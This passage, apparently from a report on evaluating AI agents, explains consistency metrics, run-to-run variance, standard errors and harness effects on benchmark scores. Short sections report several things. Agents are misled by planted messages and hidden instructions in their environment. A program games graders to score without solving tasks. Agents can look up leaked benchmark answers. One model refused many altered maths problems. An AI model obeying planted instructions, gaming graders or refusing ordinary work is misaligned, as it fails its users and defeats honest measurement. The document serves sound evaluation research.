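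Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and can be at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

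An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in this measure, which four readers reported independently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its results, explains that the original formula used a version of the variance meant for estimating a larger population from a small sample. With pass-or-fail results, this made the measured variance larger than the supposed maximum whenever the runs had different results. The score then came out negative and the program replaced it with zero, so a task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three.

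The corrected formula still flatters agents when there are few runs. If an agent's success on a task is as random as a coin flip, its true consistency is 0. But five coin flips all agree in 2 cases out of 32, split four to one in 10 cases and split three to two in 20. The average score is

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

With n runs, the excess for a task with true success rate p is 4p(1 − p)/n. It shrinks as evaluators add runs and is zero for tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, which it does correctly, not to estimate what further runs would show. Readers who want that estimate can remove the excess, which for five runs means replacing a score of S with (5S − 1)/4.

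The 15 agents' outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, or from about 0.44 to 0.84 after the correction. The corrected scores mean that two runs of the same task have the same result about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 92% of the time for the most consistent one.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. On the tracker, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Newer models did moderately better on τ-bench, but Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, even though the new models were more accurate.

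Agents varied in how they worked as well as in their results. They used similar kinds of action from run to run (similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.90), but the order of those actions was less stable (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Some of the test conditions probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Where a model allowed it, the group set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in the model's output. They warn that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. Li and colleagues ran most of their models at a temperature of 1.

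Before the final version, Princeton also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through a file that held the answer to each task and through online copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to succeed on every run, so such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. The τ-bench results are based on only 26 tasks.

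### Whether accuracy makes reliability redundant

Unless they are perfect, two equally accurate models can differ in reliability as much as the two imaginary agents do. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently accurate model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is right every time is consistent, but reply that today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that benchmark designers keep producing harder ones.

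The limits on pass^k show how close to perfect an agent must be before its accuracy settles the matter:

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

The objection holds for agents that succeed well over 99% of the time, but not for any model on Thinkingbox-bench. The average scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on that benchmark differ by about one point, yet Opus 5 succeeded on every run for nearly twice as many tasks.

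The objectors are right, however, that accuracy and consistency are connected. Outcome consistency is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. An agent that averages 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.36 for outcome consistency, because it does not fail often enough, while an agent that averages 50% can score zero. On the tracker, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent has the fifth highest, 0.80, mainly because it nearly always fails.

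Subtracting a standard percentage from a single-run score doesn't give a dependable reliability figure, because the gap between the two depends on the number of runs and on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, reports that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but that range can't be applied to other tests. On Thinkingbox-bench, requiring 20 successes out of 20 lowers Claude Opus 5's score by 29% and Kimi-K3's by 77%.

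### How often is often enough

GPT-5.4 can do 462 Thinkingbox-bench tasks if one success in 20 runs is enough, and 128 if every run must succeed. The top-ranked model also changes with the rule: Kimi-K3 leads under the lenient one, with 476 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 leads under the strict one, with 241. Choosing between these rules is the disagreement between possibilism and the success view, and more runs will not settle it because someone has to decide what success rate the work requires.

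In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. They consider average success the least informative summary of repeated runs, and one of their measures of consistency is the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. They also argue that earlier evidence may no longer apply after a company changes the model, prompt or tools.

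METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, includes the required success rate in the name of its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues report in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that the figure for leading models rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. Like any average, the horizon doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time.

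METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter because the model must succeed more often. A simple calculation shows how much difference the required rate can make. Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its 50% horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/h)

Under this assumption, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. On the same tasks, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

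Real horizons will differ from these figures because the assumption is too simple. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and a model that fails some of the short ones will have a much shorter 80% horizon. If mistakes become more likely as a task goes on, the gap between the horizons will be narrower.

Some evidence suggests that agents get worse as they go. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make long series of decisions, reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. It interprets this drop as a rising risk of error. But it also reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recover from it, so the later steps may be worse only because many of them follow from an earlier mistake. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at late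 steps only in runs with no earlier errors.

The same study concludes that every model's success rate must fall below any required level if the task is long enough, because the small risk of error at each step compounds. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in only 37% of runs. To do so in 80% of runs, it would need to get each step right 99.78% of the time.

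This reasoning assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. A programmer makes many mistakes in a week and still delivers a working program, because tests catch most of them. An agent that can find and fix its own errors can likewise finish a long task, so its ability to recover may matter more than its accuracy at each step. On Thinkingbox-bench, Li and colleagues attribute 79.9% of failures, averaged across models, to tool errors, unmet conditions and failed searches that the agent did not recover from. Their procedure checks for this kind of failure first and gives each run only one label, so the figure may include some runs that would have failed for another reason.

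## Running a whole benchmark again

Developers often publish a single score for a whole benchmark. A buyer who reads that a programming assistant scored 70% may want to know whether its developer would get 70% again, and whether an outside team would get the same score.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same team repeats a benchmark. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source programs that an agent must solve by changing the code. They ran all 500 tasks ten times with each of the 12 combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Depending on the combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the same harness at the same temperature. Many papers claim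 improvements of two or three points after running each task once, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such improvements may be noise.

### Why the score changes

Much of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and it starts early. With the model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature of 1, two runs of the same task first differed at the fifth token in the median case.

Setting the temperature to zero moved that point only to the 56th token, and it did not reduce the spread of any model's scores. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

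*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation at temperature zero mostly to arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20, but subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the server, affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

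Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". He then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

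Identical outputs let another team check a score exactly, but they don't make the score a better estimate of what the system can do, because one fixed set of outputs can still be lucky. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the system being tested. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero in the same harness, so the lower score is a poor guide to how the model performs as most people would use it.

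Agents also depend on outside services. A search engine may return different pages on different days, or respond slowly. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted any run that took more than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow server could lower an agent's score. Simulated users, such as the customers in Thinkingbox-bench, also add variation.

The grader can vary too, even when the work is identical. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The judge rejected 7.3% of the programs for running too long, and the researchers note that this verdict can differ between two submissions of the same code. When a language model does the grading, its biases are another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this error separately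 because adding questions does not reduce it. For example, a grader that favours long answers will still favour them however many questions are added.

Consistent graders can also be badly wrong. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI-written grading program that searched travel plans for any of 30 verbs. It gave "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit, and would do so on every run.

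### The error in a single score

The standard error of a score is its standard deviation across imagined repetitions of the test. Suppose a programming assistant always solves the same 350 tasks in a benchmark of 500 and always fails the other 150. Every repeat gives 70%. But a different 500 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different score, and the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is

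√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about two points. If the tasks are a random sample, the assistant's success rate on all tasks of that kind is probably between 66% and 74%.

Most agents also succeed on some tasks only some of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to apply standard statistical methods to language model tests, and Zhou and colleagues use one of them to separate the two sources of error. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

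(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which measures how much their success rates differ. The variance within tasks, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. Running the benchmark more times shrinks only the σ_w² term.

Say that a second assistant also averages 70%, with σ_b² = 0.126 and σ_w² = 0.084. (For any system that averages 70%, the two must add up to 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.) These are the standard errors of its score:

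| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.05 points |
| 500 tasks, 5 runs each | 1.69 points |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | 1.59 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1.45 points |

Doubling the number of tasks helps more than any number of reruns. Zhou and colleagues found that reruns helped even less in practice. They tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. For the median model, unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, and for the most variable model by 23%. On about 80% of problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation for reruns to average out. Reruns would probably help more at temperatures above the study's 0.3, or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

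New tasks can be expensive, since someone has to write each one and check its answer. If a new task costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the best number of runs per task for a given budget is

R* = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

For the second assistant, a new task that cost 24 times as much as a run would justify four runs per task.

The standard error for five runs of 500 tasks depends on the claim. It is 1.69 points for a claim about tasks of this kind in general. For a claim about these 500 tasks only, the choice of tasks no longer matters, and the standard error is √(0.084/2500), or 0.58 points. A common mistake is to treat the runs as 2,500 independent results, which gives 0.92 points, too small for the general claim and too large for the narrower one. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this mistake gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same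 problems.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

This ratio is 1 if each task has the same result on every run and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate. For the second assistant, it is 0.126/0.21 = 0.6.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured it by running agents up to 64 times per question. They used GAIA, whose questions come in three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. The results below are for two models with web search on the whole GAIA validation set. The last column shows the chance that two runs of the same question disagree, calculated from the published variances as 2σ_w².

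| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

At Level 3, two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was less consistent in the ordinary sense, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret its higher correlations as a sign of greater consistency. GPT-4o's correlation was low there because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions to measure. A rise in accuracy from 6.6% to 44.2%, with 64 runs of each question, can't be due to lucky runs whatever happens to the correlation, yet they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the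 correlation rises too. On FRAMES, the most accurate of eight models, GPT-5 with search, had the lowest correlation.

The estimate also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-4o at Level 3, it was 0.428 with two runs and 0.304 with 64. With few runs, much of the variation in questions' average scores is run-to-run noise, which the formula that Mustahsan and colleagues used counts as real differences between questions. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise first. The GAIA and FRAMES figures may also include inconsistency in the grader, a language model whose consistency nobody checked.

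### Separating two systems

Suppose a rival system scores 73%, three points more than the second assistant. If evaluators had tested each system on a different set of 500 tasks, the rival might have had easier ones. Testing both on the same tasks lets evaluators subtract one result from the other on each task, which cancels out much of the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models in this way. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's results, which is half what it would be with separate sets of tasks. For the two assistants, pairing therefore cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.90 points to 2.05. The gap must now exceed 4.0 points, instead of 5.7, to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a three-point gap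 is still not significant with one run per task.

Reruns help more when comparing two systems than when measuring one system's score. If the rival varies as much from run to run as the second assistant, run-to-run noise accounts for 2 × 0.084 = 0.168 of the paired variance of 0.21. Only the remaining 0.042 comes from tasks that suit one system better than the other, so unlimited reruns would cut the standard error of the difference from 2.05 points to 0.92. For this reason, Wang recommends averaging over reruns. Zhou and colleagues see little benefit because they focus mainly on the precision of one score. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

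The number of runs needed to separate the assistants depends on the claim. Suppose the true gap is three points and the evaluators want an 80% chance of finding it significant at the 5% level. Suppose also that the runs are independent, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the harness and grader stay the same. For a claim about these 500 tasks only, each system needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

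runs per task, where s is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between repeats and d is the gap. For the assistants s is 1.3 points, so three runs are enough. With 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, it takes four runs, and with their highest value of 1.8 it takes six. A two-point gap would take nine runs at the median value, and a one-point gap would take 36.

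A claim about tasks of this kind in general needs more runs. The variance of the difference, (0.042 + 0.168/R)/500, must be no larger than (0.03/2.8)², which requires 11 runs of each task for each system. If tasks that suit one system better accounted for a third of the paired variance instead of a fifth, no number of runs would be enough, and the evaluators would need more tasks. Zhou and colleagues reached this limit when, even with five runs of each problem, they could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

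Evaluators can measure the noise before comparing scores. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how models count what they see, repeated every test three times and found that two single scores had to differ by 1.93 points to count as different. It calls smaller differences flat. The standard deviation across repeats ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi-K3 in another. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of any one model's standard deviation, but Astra also varied much less than Kimi-K3 on Thinkingbox-bench.

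Few benchmark papers have taken such care. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks selected from 46,114 articles published at six leading venues between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, points out that differences reported without such tests are not all noise. A 20-point gap on 500 tasks, for example, hardly needs a test. The review by Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since 2024.

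### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

These calculations all assume that the test conditions stay the same. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) treats a model's settings, the context it receives and the wording of questions as biases, which push a score in one direction and do not average out over reruns. An outside team that uses a different harness may therefore get a very different score, however many times each team repeats the test.

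This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying moves. The score depends on how efficiently the player does so compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, as OpenAI does in its own products.

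In September 2026 the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Both scores come from games that are not public, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

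| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. When the effort level is the same, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize gives one score per setting without an error estimate, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be noise. The gap between the columns is far too large to be noise. The higher score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

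Each score is for Astra together with a harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which has a minimal memory that works the same way for every company's model, so this is the score to compare with other models' scores in that harness. It scored 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, and that score is a better guide for a customer who would use those features.

OpenAI argues that benchmarks should use the settings that customers use. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and that a shared interface keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. A shared harness can still disadvantage some models, because deleting earlier reasoning hurts a model more if it was trained to build on that reasoning. If each company chooses its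 own harness, a higher score may come from better memory software instead of a better model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

The labels are easily dropped when scores are reported. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. News outlets then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and corrects the outlet's own coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

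### What a report must state

Another team can repeat a score only if it can recreate the conditions. Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that lists the version of the benchmark, the model and its settings, its tools, the number of runs, the grading rules and any known limitations. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a report also needs to describe the harness in detail, including what the system can remember and when it forgets. Publishing the code, as ARC Prize does, is the safest way to do this. The report should also give the dates of the runs, because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name.

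Evaluators should also report how they handled failed requests. Mustahsan and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. When one model returned no response to five requests about one problem, Zhou and colleagues dropped that problem for every model, which changed scores by up to 0.72 points. Either rule is defensible, but a team that doesn't know which one was used may get a different score from identical outputs. Zhou and colleagues also list exceptions to their settings, such as 20 requests to GPT-4.1 with half the usual limit on output length.

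Readers need the result of every run on every task to make paired comparisons or to separate the two kinds of variance. Researchers at Princeton University also ask for full transcripts, which show what an agent did to reach its result. They want anyone making claims about a system to say whether it will work alone or under supervision, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks but too low for one that acts by itself.

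Evaluators should state the claim that each error bar supports. After five runs of each of the 500 tasks, they could report the second programming assistant's score as 70% with a named version of the harness, with a standard error of 0.6 points for these tasks and 1.7 points for tasks of this kind in general.

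## Telling a trick from a general skill

Five runs of all 500 tasks can cut the error in the second programming assistant's score to 0.6 points, but they don't show how the assistant got that score. A rerun keeps every feature of a test the same, including any that a trick depends on, so a trick such as the purchasing assistant's expired offer can succeed repeatedly.

Evaluators try to expose a trick by changing something that should not matter to a system with the general skill, then checking whether the system still succeeds. They can change a task's wording, its numbers, its surroundings or the way they grade it, or they can replace it with a new task of the same kind. A fall in the success rate means something different in each case and doesn't always mean that the system was using a trick.

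### Wording

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading model, a very simple task. They made random lists of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times the first word appeared. They used 500 lists for each combination of list length and condition. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| List length | Question before list | Question after list | Question before list, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" | Question before list, about 70% "mango" |
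|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

When GPT-4 counted mangoes in lists of 20 words, moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 points, and replacing the fruit with a dog and a houseplant lowered it by 19. The usual 95% margin of error for the 48.2% score is 4.4 points, which accounts only for random variation in the lists. Testing the model on another 5,000 lists would shrink that margin, but the score would be no better a guide to how well the model counts under a different wording.

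Ball and colleagues call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name that goes back to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter happens to pick easy nouns and hard verbs, and another does the reverse. Each tests hundreds of people, and they reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. Testing more people doesn't help, because everyone in each experiment spells the same words. The experimenters treated their words as a fixed effect, as if any other words would have given the same result, when the words were a sample from a large and varied population.

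The remedy is to sample wordings as well as questions. Jo and Wilson define a model's true accuracy on a question as its average accuracy across all natural phrasings, and estimate it by generating many rewordings of each question. They tested seven small open models on eight sets of tasks and found that the benchmark's own wording gave a biased score in 38 of the 56 cases. The bias was as large as 15 points, and it raised some scores and lowered others.

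A lower score after rewording may therefore mean only that the original wording happened to suit the model. Success under one wording and failure under nearly all the others is stronger evidence of a trick. GPT-4's counting did not fit that pattern, since the new wording improved it. Ball and colleagues decline to say whether GPT-4 could count, because the answer varied too much with the phrasing. They also note that they did not ask the model to reason step by step, and that counting may be unusually hard for models of this design.

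Newer models are less affected by altered text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested eight models. The leading models were largely unaffected, while open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered problems. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it did not try, so those failures are poor evidence about its mathematical ability.

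Evaluators must also separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. *FormInv* (2026) gave nine models mathematical theorems restated in equivalent ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but consistent on only half of its theorems, while DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and consistent on 82%. Random errors unrelated to wording would produce similar results, with all five attempts at a theorem succeeding 47% of the time at Claude's accuracy and 83% at DeepSeek's. To show that wording is the cause, evaluators need to run the original wording repeatedly, with as many runs as they give the new wordings.

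### Numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a system has a method or only memorized answers. Ball and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to multiply. It got every product of two-digit numbers right, but only 55.2% with three-digit numbers, 3.2% with four-digit numbers and none with five-digit numbers. That fall could reflect difficulty, since multiplying longer numbers takes more steps. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for another of their results. GPT-4 got 80% right when a four-digit number came before a two-digit number, but only 69% when the order was reversed, which doesn't change the answer.

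GPT-4's wrong answers suggest how it was working. Asked for 6438 × 9038, it gave 58169844 instead of 58186644. Dziri and colleagues had earlier found that the first two and last two digits of such answers were almost always correct. One can get the first two digits from the beginnings of the two numbers and the last two from their ends, without doing the multiplication in between. This trick gives only part of the answer, but a grader that checked only those four digits would have passed GPT-4 nearly every time.

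The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, from a 2025 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They made 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems from a public benchmark, GSM8K, with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models do not really reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, so the change was not neutral. To separate the two explanations, they used a model that can be written as

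log(p / (1 − p)) = a_i + b × (new version) + c × γ

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a_i is a baseline for problem i, and "new version" is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original. The term γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. A problem with the numbers 5, 12 and 300 has γ = 4.26, and multiplying all three by ten raises it to 7.26. If b is well below zero even with γ in the equation, the model does worse on new versions for some reason other than the size of the numbers.

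Larger numbers accounted for half of the eight significant cases. The original claim was too broad, but the re-test does not show that the other models were unaffected, because a small fall is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. If no model had been affected, a 5% test would have flagged about one model in 20 by chance, not eight.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the GSM-Symbolic versions, which use new numbers. A large drop, after allowing for the size of the new numbers, would suggest that the model had memorised answers. The observed drop is too small to be much evidence of memorisation, at least in school arithmetic.

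### Surroundings

An agent can also depend on features of its environment that aren't in the task description. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added up to four hazards to the environment of each of 618 tasks from AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps, without changing the instruction or the correct final state. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a payment password to one the user has chosen. In the altered version, a friend has emailed to suggest a different password.

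With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Lia and Dipta also planted the hazards one at a time. Messages from people with no authority to change the task had the largest effect, causing agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks they had previously passed. The figure was 21.8% for server errors that left it unclear whether a change had gone through, 19.3% for requests to alter an app outside the task, and 9.7% for instructions hidden in a record.

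Lia and Dipta then asked whether agents could no longer solve some tasks at all or had become less consistent at solving them. Thirteen models attempted every task four times. They count a task as a loss of capability if the model no longer solves it on any attempt, and as a loss of reliability if the model solves it on some attempts but not all.

| Model | Clean, average success | All hazards, average success | All hazards, solved at least once in four |
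|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | 23.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 39.8% | 25.5% | 47.4% |

All 13 models lost more capability than reliability. Every model except the small Qwen model in the last row solved fewer tasks in four attempts with the hazards than in one attempt without them. Retrying helps little when an agent makes the same misjudgment each time. GPT-5.6 Sol also became less consistent, as the gap between tasks it solved at least once and tasks it solved every time grew from 9 points to 27.

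Four attempts are too few to show that an agent can't solve a task. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails four times in a row 41% of the time, so it could probably still solve some of the "lost" tasks occasionally.

"Loss of capability" is also a slightly misleading name. An agent that sets the friend's password still knows how to set a password, but it has failed to work out whose instructions counted, which the clean version never required. The fall indicates that the clean tests covered a narrower skill than their users probably assumed, not that the agents had been using a trick.

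The size of the fall depends on how the researchers built the hazards. Hidden instructions reduced the number of tasks passed by 3.6% when they were in an email and by 24.3% when they were in a text message. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, which made it more likely to meet the hazard. They added the same sentence to the clean versions, so the comparison is fair, but the fall might be smaller for an agent without that instruction.

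### The grader

Evaluators can also regrade the system's existing work with a different grader. If the score falls, either the old grader accepted bad work or the new one rejected good work, and someone has to read the work to find out which.

Many graders accept work they should reject. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The audit did not measure how often models had exploited these weaknesses. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had none left within three rounds.

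A simple check is to test an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists the customer service benchmark τ-bench among the benchmarks that such an agent could partly pass. Lia and Dipta ran this check on all 3,678 versions of their tasks, and the agent failed every one.

Faults in a test can lower scores as well. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks and reports critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong reference answers, in over 25.7% of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Some of that rise could be spurious, because the average would also go up if the agent had wrongly flagged hard tasks as faulty.

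A rigid grader can make a model seem to have lost a skill. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on a reasoning benchmark fell by 47% after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had stopped teaching it where to end. When they corrected this and trained it again on the same data, its score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further training. Since the low score came from the failure to stop, a grader that scored only the first answer might have shown little or no fall.

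### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

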